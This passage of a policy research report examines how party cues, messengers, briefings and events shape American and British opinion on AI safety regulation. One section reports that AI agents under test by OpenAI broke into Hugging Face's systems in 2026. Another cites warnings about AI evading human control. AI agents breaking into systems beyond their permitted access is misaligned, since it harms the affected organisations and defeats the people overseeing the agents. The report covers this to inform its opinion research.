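*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found much the same for a different pair of sources, an AI model and a human policy expert. In the experiment, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages changed their views by 9.7 points on average. Whether the label named the AI or the expert as the author made no significant difference, although nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it. The argument therefore seems to matter more than the label when the source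 is anonymous and has no party, unlike a famous politician.

### What happens when a party leader is involved

No published experiment seems to have attributed the same AI safety policy in turn to Trump, Democratic leaders, scientists, company heads and religious leaders, and reported the effects by party. The closest evidence is about other subjects.

Ma and Miles (2025) randomised the parties' positions on a hypothetical trade agreement in two survey experiments. People's support fell significantly when their own party opposed the agreement or when the other party supported it. If opinion on AI regulation works the same way, a testing bill could lose Republican support because Democrats had championed it, even if Trump never mentioned it.

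Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* describes a randomised experiment by Politico and the polling firm Public First. The median Trump supporter would accept about $65 more a month in taxes for a bill Trump endorsed. His endorsement had a larger effect than those of Republican lawmakers, by some measures more than twice as large. His supporters largely ignored Democratic endorsements.

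Survey respondents don't have to pay the tax they accept, so the $65 probably overstates what people would really pay. But Republicans usually have firm views on taxes, and Trump still changed their answers. Most people have weaker views on AI, which should make them easier to persuade. However, Republicans have heard prominent figures on their own side contradict Trump on AI, which should weaken his influence on them.

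In the largest experiment on AI policy, Battiston and colleagues found that political statements about AI and jobs reduced support for the more extreme petitions. They conclude that AI may not polarise people as earlier economic shocks did. But the statements came from an invented politician, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to a politician they have supported for years.

For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against preemption. Each respondent considered a Democratic or a Republican congressional candidate with one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres. Respondents then said whether this would make them more or less likely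 to vote for the candidate.

Supporting liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, even among Trump voters, but not in other states. This suggests that Republicans don't accept a position just because a Republican candidate holds it.

The result for those 17 states needs confirmation. Toscano and Stone grouped the states this way only after noticing that Republicans in the states they had surveyed in depth differed from Republicans elsewhere. Splitting the sample by two parties, three positions, three types of state and two types of voter would leave an average of only about 170 people in each combination. Respondents were also predicting their own votes, which people do poorly. Above all, the experiment measured how a position affects support for a candidate, while a test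 of party cues would measure how a candidate affects support for the position.

The same survey asked people whether they agreed with statements by Pope Leo XIV, Senator Josh Hawley, the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, David Sacks and Marc Andreessen, without showing the speakers' names. The pope's statement was the most popular, with 60% agreement, compared with 44% for Hawley's and 32% for Andreessen's. Because the names were hidden, the ranking doesn't show that religious leaders make good messengers. The statements also differed in content. The pope had asked AI developers to cultivate moral discernment, which few people would oppose, while Andreessen had called developing AI a moral obligation. Showing the names to a random half of respondents would have tested whether the speaker affected agreement.

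### Whom people trust about AI

Americans distrust many of the people who might speak to them about AI. Quinnipiac found that three-quarters have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Johnson (2026) argues in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that this distrust could affect elections. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that in an earlier Quinnipiac poll, 76% thought businesses weren't open enough about how they use AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times.

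Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, according to a 2025 study by Dror Walter and colleagues described by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. The main reason was a belief that AI research is causing unintended consequences. But political ideology predicted views of AI scientists much less well than it predicted views of climate scientists. AI scientists might therefore be less divisive messengers than climate scientists, even though they are less admired.

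Distrust of company leaders can be a reason to want safety standards, because someone who thinks an executive is dishonest has little reason to accept his voluntary promises. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

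### Warnings from people who build AI

It is less clear whether the same executive helps the case for standards when he warns about AI himself. He knows the technology, and he seems to be speaking against his own interest. In a 1978 study, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken found that speakers were more persuasive when they took a position listeners didn't expect from them. But listeners may suspect that an executive who calls his product dangerous is advertising how powerful it is, or wants rules that smaller rivals can't afford, and they may wonder why he keeps building it.

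The most direct evidence comes from the Engagious focus groups, where warnings from AI company leaders worked fairly well on liberals but not on conservatives. This is surprising because Republicans view AI companies more favourably than Democrats do. One explanation is that people who like these companies expect growth and useful products from them, and so find predictions of disaster harder to believe. If so, people who trust a company won't necessarily be persuaded by its leaders' warnings.

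National polls show no clear effect on public opinion from warnings within the AI industry. By late September 2026, several AI companies had called for a slowdown, and a researcher at Anthropic had publicly resigned over the risk of human extinction. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed news of the companies' calls. Yet the share who thought AI was developing too fast was almost the same in AP-NORC's September poll as in Pew's February survey. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change small enough to be due to chance.

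The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) links that month's fears to "warnings from industry figures", but a single poll taken after the warnings can't show what people thought before them. The warnings may have changed how strongly people felt without changing how many agreed. There is no sign that they reduced concern.

A researcher who resigns should be more credible than a chief executive, because she gives up her pay and has no product to sell. This is only a prediction, since no study seems to have tested it by randomly attributing the same warning to one or the other. Until one does, campaigners speaking to conservatives would be wise to rely on a documented incident rather than on executives' authority.

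### Which bills divided state legislators

In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how AI becomes a partisan issue. They surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, as a follow-up to an email experiment, and examined debates over AI laws in three states.

Republicans and Democrats in the survey largely agreed about the problem. Overall, 65% thought it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait. Social and ethical risks were a major concern for 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. The parties differed over what government should do. Most Republicans preferred softer oversight, and only 38% chose formal regulation, compared with 67% of Democrats. Republicans were also about 31 points less supportive of giving government more capacity and expertise in AI.

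Among the legislators surveyed, 45% supported requiring companies to carry out risk assessments for certain AI products, the proposal closest to a safety standard. Jacobson and colleagues report no party difference on it (p = 0.20). But the survey included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, and in groups that small, a p-value of 0.20 corresponds to a gap of about 12 points, so the survey can't show that the parties agreed. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

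The debates show what legislators did when they had to vote.

| Law | What it required | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to the workings of tools that assess defendants before trial | Unanimous support |
| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent before AI reviews a job applicant's video interview | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on the race of applicants and hires when AI alone selects people for in-person interviews | A small bloc of Republicans opposed |
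| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers to test their pricing for discrimination and report the results | Party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022 | A pause on new facial recognition in policing and public schools, with interim rules | Republicans divided |

Racial bias often divided legislators. Idaho's bill originally required proof that the tools were free from bias, and some legislators denied that any racial bias existed. The bill's Republican sponsor then emphasised that nobody could see how the tools weighed different facts about a defendant. The legislature dropped the requirement to prove fairness, kept the transparency requirement and passed the bill unanimously. In Illinois, Republican opposition appeared when lawmakers went from requiring that applicants be told about AI to requiring the collection of data on race, even though the new rule had no enforcement mechanism.

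The witnesses also mattered. In Colorado's insurance debate, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the bill or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. Legislators had seen that kind of fight many times. A year later, six academics supported the facial recognition bill, and only two industry representatives opposed it. The companies that sold the technology got little help from the police and other users, and some of those users wanted a pause.

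Businesses can also push Republicans towards regulation. Idaho's bail insurers supported the transparency bill because risk assessments threatened their trade, and the head of their association helped to draft it.

Stricter rules didn't always produce more division. Colorado's pause on facial recognition was among the toughest of these measures, and legislators discussed racial bias during the debate, but it still won Republican votes. Jacobson and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that the bill covered both schools and policing, which kept it from becoming another argument about criminal justice. They call this tactic "subsystem shopping", meaning that supporters choose which existing policy area to attach a new issue to.

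The cases can't show which feature made the difference, because the subject, the witnesses and the type of rule all changed at once. They also include only bills that passed, so the study would leave out any testing bill that party division defeated in another state.

A bill that requires developers to test whether their AI systems can help people make biological weapons would avoid some of these triggers. The danger is new, it has no obvious connection to race, and academics can explain it. But the bill would be formal regulation, it would probably need more government expertise, and large AI companies might oppose it. Jacobson and colleagues warn that developers have become better at coordinated lobbying since 2022, so opposition may be stronger than it was in Colorado that year.

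### Republicans against Republicans

By 2026, Republican politicians disagreed openly about AI. Trump backed fast development. Toscano and Stone describe how his party's leaders in Congress twice tried and failed to add preemption to must-pass bills, after which he ordered officials to propose a national framework that would place minimal burdens on AI companies. But Hawley, also a Republican, has said that AI works "against the working man". Steve Bannon, a close Trump ally, has called for federal action, as has the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders.

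Republican voters are divided too. *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports a May poll in which Trump voters were more optimistic about AI than Kamala Harris voters, but wary of letting the industry develop without government safeguards. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said that Republican voters were "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome here".

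Researchers disagree about how far voters have already split along party lines. In a survey reported in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 58% of Americans wanted strict government regulation of AI, with majorities in both parties. The researchers had expected a partisan divide. But in research described in PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, party affiliation predicted people's views on regulating technology.

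Both can be right, because a majority of each party can support regulation while one majority is larger. A party gap also doesn't prove that voters are following their leaders. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that Democrats in the United States and Greens in Germany supported moderating what AI produces more than other voters did, and attributed this partly to signals from party leaders. But the same gap would appear if people who worry about discrimination both joined those parties and wanted moderation.

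Party gaps don't always grow when an issue becomes prominent. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Republican local officials supported regulation less than Democratic ones, but that the gap didn't change significantly between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention. Publicity alone may not divide people by party if party leaders haven't yet taken sides.

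### Whether cross-party support will last

Broad support for regulating AI will probably survive in both parties as long as well-known Republicans keep disagreeing about it. A Republican who distrusts AI companies can follow Hawley or Bannon without feeling disloyal. Support for a particular bill is more fragile, especially if Democrats write it and Trump attacks it by name.

Suppose 75% of Republicans favour mandatory testing, and Trump's opposition turns a fifth of those supporters against it. Support would fall by 15 points, far more than one message usually changes opinion in randomised experiments on AI, but 60% of Republicans would still be in favour. A Republican legislator might still vote against the bill, because the voters who follow Trump most closely often vote in primaries, and few of the 60% still in favour would choose another candidate because of AI testing.

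A Republican co-sponsor should therefore help a testing bill more than another Democratic one would, and a bill that lets Trump claim credit should be safer than one presented as a rebuke to him. If he endorsed mandatory testing, Republican support would probably rise, but some Democrats might start looking for faults in the bill.

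## What moves legislators and officials

A campaign for mandatory testing eventually has to persuade legislators. Voters only have to decide whether they like the idea, but legislators also have to consider how their party, constituents and donors will react, whether the bill would work as drafted, and which other issue they would set aside to work on it.

Time may be the tightest of these limits. Noveck (2025) told a congressional subcommittee that Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year. That is more than 400 a day for each member, and the number of congressional staff has been falling. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025), a policy adviser at ControlAI, writes that British MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom focus on constituents' problems, and that some members of the House of Lords have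 none. She estimates that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI.

Legislators therefore depend on other people to tell them what a bill would do, and many of those people have a stake in the outcome. *The State AI Policy Forum* (Kshirsagar, 2025) describes state legislators caught between industry lobbyists who warn against regulation and advocacy groups that warn about AI. According to figures that García Martínez quotes from another advocate, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, though many of them must have worked on tax, competition and other subjects. Universities also offer advice. Kshirsagar's forum at Princeton is for state legislators and their staff, and Stanford HAI (2026) runs a "boot camp" on AI for people who work in Congress.

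State legislators also respond to national politicians and to people in their own state, most strongly to politically engaged partisans there. *Bottom Up?*, the study behind this finding, is based on more than 122 million Twitter messages from 2018 and 2021, and is summarised in *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) by CSMaP, a New York University research centre. Broad public support for AI rules may therefore have little effect on legislators if few of these partisans talk about the rules.

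### An experiment on 7,300 legislative offices

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment on what gets legislators' attention on AI. In late 2021, the two political scientists worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 offices, covering all US state legislators. They randomly assigned each office one of six emails.

The emails combined three kinds of content with two frames. The content was a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, for the control group, background on the think tank with a link to its website. The competition frame emphasised AI's economic and geopolitical importance, for example with a story about growing competition between the United States and China. The ethics frame emphasised AI's social effects, for example with a story about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.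 Every email also invited the legislator to a webinar that December.

Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on a link to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control emails, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%. Schiff and Schiff treat these two results as equal, and report that the competition and ethics frames also did equally well, regardless of party.

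Their abstract and their own summary for the London School of Economics give these increases only in relative terms, without the share of control offices that engaged. The practical size of the effect depends heavily on that share. As a hypothetical example, if 5% of control offices had engaged, a 34% increase would mean one more engaged office for every 60 emails. If 30% had, it would mean one more for every ten.

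Clicks and webinar registrations also don't measure support or votes. An aide may have clicked without telling the legislator. Schiff and Schiff's summary calls the stories "persuasive", but a legislator who opposes regulation could easily click on a story about competition with China. The control emails linked to an organisation's website while the others offered a story or a fact sheet, so some of the effect may come from having something more interesting to click on. The experiment still shows how to get a busy office to look at something, which is useful.

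Offices in well-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet passed AI laws. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures with the least expertise are therefore the hardest to reach with information.

The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT's release. An email about AI was probably unusual then, and now it competes with many others. Legislators in states with more experience of AI responded less, which suggests that such emails may have lost some of their effect. But legislators may also have more reason to open them now that voters ask about AI. Nobody seems to have published a replication. A new version could include a frame about losing control of AI, which the original didn't test.

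### Whether a briefing wins support for a bill

Experiments on other subjects have measured actions closer to a vote. Adam Zelizer, who worked for the Veterans' Caucus in a Southern state legislature, prepared briefings on 16 real bills and chose four at random for each legislator. He told the Niskanen Center, in *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, that he briefed about 75 legislators in person. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) reports that legislators were 60% more likely to support a bill after a briefing on it, an increase of about five percentage points in the share who cosponsored it.

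One of the bills had a drafting flaw, and legislators who heard the critical briefing on it were less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. This result comes from only one bill, but it supports the idea that legislators care whether a proposal would work. The briefings also divided legislators further, because they convinced those already inclined to support a bill but not those unlikely to support it.

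Zelizer was on the legislature's staff, so *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested whether the same kind of information works when it comes from a lobbyist. The paper reports four experiments run in two states between 2016 and 2018.

| Experiment | Legislators | Who informed them, and how | Measure of support | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | A disabled veteran who campaigned for veterans, in person | Cosponsoring a bill | None detected |
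| 1 | The same 81 | A legislative staffer, in person | Cosponsoring a bill | +4 points |
| 2 | 210 | A private college's lobbyist, by email | Tweeting support | None detected |
| 3 | 206 | The same lobbyist, by email and post | Tweeting support | None detected |
| 4 | 196 | The president of a colleges' association, by email | Tweeting support | Nobody tweeted |

Camp and colleagues conclude that information can change legislators' positions but that legislators are wary of it when it comes from lobbyists. The comparison in the first experiment is weak evidence for this because it involved one advocate and one staffer, who may also have differed in skill. The staffer was apparently Zelizer himself, since the paper says the same person gave the briefings in the earlier study.

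The sample was also small, with only 24 legislators assigned to the advocate and four bills each. By a rough calculation, that gives a margin of error of about ±8 points, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the staffer's. The staffer's effect was more than 10 points before the researchers adjusted for two popular bills that had, by chance, come up more often in his briefings.

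The email experiments are better evidence that lobbyists' information has little effect, because they covered almost the whole legislature. Repeating the information didn't help either. The college's lobbyist asked all the legislators to tweet support for student aid but sent his research to only some of them. Legislators who were sent it in both years tweeted support 1.2% of the time, while those who were sent it in neither year did so 2.4% of the time. But a legislator can support student aid without tweeting about it.

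Other experiments that Camp and colleagues summarise suggest that the setting and the messenger matter. Christian Grose and colleagues found that lobbying legislators' staff raised the legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner rather than meeting in the capitol. Alan Yan found that a phone call from an interest group had no effect on legislators' support, but found some evidence that calls from constituents did.

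None of these bills was about AI. Student aid and help for veterans are familiar causes, but many legislators know little about testing AI models, so a briefing could teach them more. On an AI bill, they would also hear from well-funded opponents, unlike the legislators in the veterans experiment. If Camp and colleagues are right about credibility, advocates should put some effort into informing the advisers whom legislators already trust. Kiri Wagstaff became such an adviser after working on machine learning at NASA for two decades, and describes the experience in *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (2025).

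Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbying may also have more influence when legislators are setting the agenda or drafting a bill. The lobbyists in their study arrived when the bills were largely final. Early AI policy was short of usable text. Schiff, in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, found that broad statements about AI ethics often failed to become specific policies, perhaps because the available solutions were not technically feasible or acceptable to policymakers. Advocates can provide details that a busy office can't easily work out, such as which models a testing rule would cover, who would run the tests and what would happen after a failure.

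### Whom legislators and officials say they listen to

Jacobson and colleagues asked 129 state legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to each on AI policy. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did, and ranked members of the public higher too. Democrats ranked academics, the federal government and international bodies higher than Republicans did.

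On average, legislators in both parties ranked academics second on ethical and social issues and third on security and economic competitiveness. An academic may therefore be a safer witness for a testing bill than an activist or an executive, though these rankings show only whom legislators say they would listen to.

Like the public, legislators support general aims more than specific requirements. In the same survey, 96% of them supported the careful management of AI and 64% supported privacy legislation, but fewer than half supported mandatory risk assessments. Knowing that a legislator supports careful management therefore barely helps predict how they would vote.

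*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports on surveys of 524 elected county, town and city officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. Support for government regulation rose significantly between the surveys, and by 2023 a majority of Republican officials supported it too. Most officials also favoured rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair, but they strongly opposed a universal basic income.

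ChatGPT was released between the two surveys and may well explain the rise, though the surveys can't separate its effect from the effects of other events. The officials didn't feel informed enough to make decisions about AI and didn't expect to make any within the next few years. These surveys and the one of state legislators are now mainly of historical interest because they were done before AI companies and their opponents were spending heavily on elections.

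### Whether Congress follows public talk about AI

When the public talks more about AI, members of Congress seem to talk about it more too. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared 4.9 million public tweets tagged #AI to 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress from 2017 to 2019. He sorted the tweets by whether they mentioned innovation, ethics or international competition, and some mentioned more than one.

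The table shows how congressional tweets on AI changed in weeks when public tweeting was one standard deviation higher.

| Subject | Usual congressional tweets per week | Additional tweets | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 4% | 0.733 |

The link in the other direction was much weaker, with more congressional tweeting associated with only 2% more public tweeting. The pattern held when Schiff tested whether public tweets in one week predicted congressional tweets in later weeks, which makes it more likely that Congress was following the public. But he warns against reading this as causal, because an outside event could have prompted both groups to tweet.

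Schiff also concludes that the public influences Congress only when it discusses AI in general or its economic side, but the figures don't establish that. The effect for innovation passes the usual threshold for statistical significance and the effect for ethics doesn't, but the two differ by only 0.2 tweets a week, with a margin of error of roughly ±0.5. The public may therefore have had as much influence on ethics as on innovation.

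People who tweet with #AI are also an unrepresentative sample of the public. Many of them presumably work in technology, and only 5% to 8% of their messages mentioned ethics. Over the same three years, the share of Congress's AI tweets that mentioned ethics rose from almost none to about half. Members must have picked up that interest mostly from other people, such as journalists, researchers or advocacy groups. News coverage is a plausible source, since weeks with more *New York Times* articles on AI had 13% more congressional tweets about AI.

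### What politicians think voters want

Politicians often misjudge the opinions of the voters they are trying to follow. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed American state politicians in 2012 and 2014 and found that members of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, with Republicans making larger errors. In a 2019 study by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes, senior congressional aides also misjudged opinion in their own districts, and aides who relied more on business and conservative groups for information made larger errors.

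These studies were not about AI, but if the same bias applies, offices that hear mostly from technology companies will underestimate public support for safety standards. A legislator could also overestimate how much the issue matters to voters. ControlAI shows British parliamentarians a YouGov poll it commissioned in which 87% of people wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. García Martínez says parliamentarians have generally responded well to this. A legislator who relies on that figure alone might expect voters to punish her for opposing a testing bill, which is doubtful when so few of them rank AI as a top priority.

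Researchers could find out which mistake is more common by asking legislators to guess how many of their constituents support a given standard and how many would name AI as the most important issue. They could then compare both guesses with surveys of the legislators' districts.

Telling politicians what their voters think sometimes changes what they do. In a 2008 experiment in New Mexico, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave a random half of state legislators the results of a poll of their districts on a spending proposal. Those legislators were more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter later offered officials reports on their constituents' opinions on several issues, but found the offer didn't make the officials' beliefs about those opinions more accurate.

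The New Mexico poll may have worked because it was about one proposal that legislators would soon vote on. Most AI polls are much less useful to a legislator. A national poll of 1,000 people includes only about two from each congressional district, so she can reasonably say that it doesn't describe her voters.

### Briefings in the British Parliament

ControlAI's work in Britain is the best-documented attempt to brief legislators on existential risk from AI, but most of the documentation comes from the campaign and its allies. From late 2024, ControlAI's staff contacted parliamentarians they didn't know and offered them a 45-minute meeting, at the end of which they asked them to support a short public statement.

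García Martínez begins these meetings by showing parliamentarians the 2023 statement on extinction risk and its signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of the largest AI companies. She then explains the signatories' concerns. If she opened by claiming that AI could cause extinction, listeners would immediately ask why they should believe her. She also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which have to meet safety standards before the public uses them. She brings recent press articles, which parliamentarians often ask to keep.

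By May 2025, García Martínez had briefed about 70 parliamentarians, and about one in three of them had supported the statement. Her *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* puts the number of supporters at over 100 by February 2026. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author, counts 125 by 5 May. It also reports that about 48.5% of the parliamentarians who hadn't already backed the campaign did so after a meeting.

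Early on, staffers and MPs told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". Politicians did sign, which disproves the prediction even without a control group. The mention of existential risk did not stop them from taking a public position, although it may have come last when Americans ranked messages.

It is less clear what they were agreeing to. The statement says that prominent scientists and executives have called extinction risk a priority, which is true whether or not the signatory shares their fear. It says specialised AI boosts growth and public services. It also asks the government to deliver on "its promise" of binding regulation of the most powerful systems, so a Labour MP could sign it just to hold her party to its word. Signing the statement doesn't show support for the prohibition on superintelligence that ControlAI now wants.

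The figures also don't show how many parliamentarians the briefings persuaded. Those who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more worried than those who ignore the email, and some might have signed without a meeting. Parliamentarians also heard about AI risk elsewhere. A House of Lords Library briefing, prepared for a question to the government, quoted a warning from the head of MI5 about autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. García Martínez herself attributes part of the growing interest to deepfakes and the speed of AI development.

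She says that after the first 40 or 50 supporters, the campaign began to spread on its own, as members introduced her to colleagues and felt safer joining people they trusted. The totals partly support this. ControlAI gained about four supporters a month up to May 2025 and about eight a month from then until February 2026. From February to May, however, it gained no more than about eight a month, so growth had stopped accelerating. In late July, Fortune (2026) still gave the total as more than 125.

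Emails from the public seem to have mattered less. The campaign's British subscribers sent more than 10,000, and lgonza estimates that five to ten signatures came from the emails alone. The emails may also have made some parliamentarians more willing to accept a meeting.

ControlAI could measure the effect of its briefings by approaching a random half of the remaining MPs first. After six months, it could compare how many in each half had signed the statement or asked a question in Parliament about advanced AI. MPs in the first half would talk to those in the second, so the comparison would probably understate the effect, but it would be much better evidence than a conversion rate.

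lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it was among the fastest and most efficient. The assessment discloses a conflict of interest, as its writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. In the assessment's favour, they chose well-known and fairly successful campaigns. Zero Hour, a climate campaign that they consider the closest match, won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years. That is 45 a year, compared with about 94 for ControlAI, but Zero Hour asked them to back a particular bill. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in a year, about twice as many as ControlAI did in 16 months, though it had better connections and a far more familiar issue.

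Awareness alone also left some politicians unsure what to do. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She now suggests next steps earlier in the meeting. ControlAI has since helped supporters draft an amendment on emergency shutdown powers and a bill against superintelligence. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

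Of ControlAI's 125 supporters in May, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 7% of MPs supported the campaign. ControlAI has concentrated on backbenchers, while AI companies mostly go to ministers. lgonza counted 314 AI-related ministerial meetings in official disclosures covering 15 months at the department responsible for AI. Industry was represented nearly nine times as often as everyone else. ControlAI had no ministerial meetings there, though it did brief the prime minister's office. Since the government controls most of Parliament's time, ControlAI would need either ministers' agreement or a much larger backbench revolt to get a law passed.

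## What happened after real events and real campaigns

Researchers can't randomly assign countries to have a cyberattack or an election, so they mostly study how such events affect opinion by comparing polls from before and after. A lot else usually happens between the polls, so something else may have caused any change in opinion.

### What a change over time can show

The change between two polls is a sum:

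observed change = effect of the event + effect of everything else that happened + sampling error

Larger samples reduce sampling error, but they don't separate an event's effect from whatever else changed between polls. Two designs help with that. The first uses polls that were already under way when the event happened, and compares people interviewed the day before with people interviewed the day after. Little else changes in that time, but the comparison captures only the first reaction.

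The other design uses a comparison group. Suppose the share of people who rank AI among their top priorities rises from 10% to 24% in a state full of advertisements about data centres, and from 10% to 19% in a similar state with hardly any. Of the 14-point rise in the first state, 9 points would probably have happened anyway, so the advertisements probably caused the other 5. This works only if the share would have risen equally in both states without the advertisements. Often it wouldn't have, because campaigns tend to advertise where people already care about an issue.

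No published study of opinion on AI regulation seems to have used either design. What exists is mostly plain before-and-after comparison, plus election results.

### Searches after the reporting of Adam Raine's death

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, widely reported event that draws attention to a problem. For AI, a good candidate is the press coverage in late August 2025 of Adam Raine's suicide. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI regulation" rose together with searches about AI and suicide, and that the open letters and summits of 2023 had produced no such rise.

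The timing and content of the Raine stories both fit the rise in searches for "AI regulation". Raine's parents had sued OpenAI, so the stories were about a company's responsibility, and readers might well have looked up what the law required. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political network that opposes strict AI rules, launched the same month, and some people may have searched for the term after reading about that. The start of the school year is a less likely cause, since it should have produced a similar rise in 2023 and 2024.

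Google Trends, the usual source for search data, reports searches as a share of their peak in the period. A line near zero in 2023 means there were few searches compared with the later peak, but they could still have doubled that year.

The policies that followed were mostly about chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks, and in October 2025 California's governor signed a law requiring companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Neither measure gave anyone power to test the most advanced models for catastrophic risks. Legislators had introduced the California bill in January, three months before Raine died, so his case can't have started it, though it may have helped it pass. This fits the political scientist Thomas Birkland's finding that disasters lead to new policy mainly when an organised group is ready to use them.

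### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The news came out the same month, and investigators published their reports in late August. The incident was a real, if limited, example of loss of control for people who had dismissed the idea as science fiction.

The table shows what happened to the answers when Reuters/Ipsos and Navigator Research asked Americans the same questions at different times.

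| Question | Earlier | Later | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could threaten humanity's future (Reuters/Ipsos) | About 62%, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 | About 0 |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator) | 60%, December 2025 | 66%, October 2026 | +6 |
| AI among the top five priorities (Navigator) | 7%, December 2025 | 21%, October 2026 | +14 |
| The same question | 11%, August 2026 | 21%, October 2026 | +10 |

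The share of people who believed AI could threaten humanity hardly changed. If each poll had about 1,200 respondents, the margin of error for the change is about ±4 points, so a small shift could have gone unnoticed. The polls also measured only whether people thought AI "could" threaten humanity, so someone who put the danger at 5% in 2025 and at 20% a year later might have said yes both times.

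Salience rose 14 points, and support for more regulation rose less than half as much. If Navigator interviewed about 1,000 people each time, the margin of error is about ±3 points for the rise in salience and at least ±4 for the rise in support.

It is harder to say whether people came to see AI regulation as more urgent. Fox News asked about this in May 2026, before the break-in, and the question is worth asking again. The share of people who thought AI was developing too fast was almost the same in polls from February and September.

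The timing suggests that the break-in itself didn't cause most of the rise in salience. In August, weeks after the news broke, the share of people choosing AI as a priority was still 11%, and most participants in Engagious' dial tests that month hadn't heard of the incident. The share then nearly doubled in two months, while Americans heard about further incidents, AI companies' calls for a slowdown, and the White House's agreement with those companies. They also saw many election advertisements about data centres, so some who chose AI as a priority may have been thinking of their electricity bills.

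### The moratorium that lost 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz pushed to limit state laws through the Senate's version. Supporters relied on the arguments about China and conflicting state laws.

Many of the influential opponents were Republicans. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the moratorium, and so did 17 Republican governors. They objected that the moratorium would cancel state protections, including some for children, without replacing them. Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose home state of Tennessee protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, first negotiated a shorter moratorium with Cruz. She then abandoned the deal and sponsored an amendment to remove the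 moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July.

The margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Once it was clearly going to fail, its supporters had little reason to go on record defending it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. The outcome had depended on a few Republicans, because a budget bill needs only a simple majority and Democrats already opposed the moratorium.

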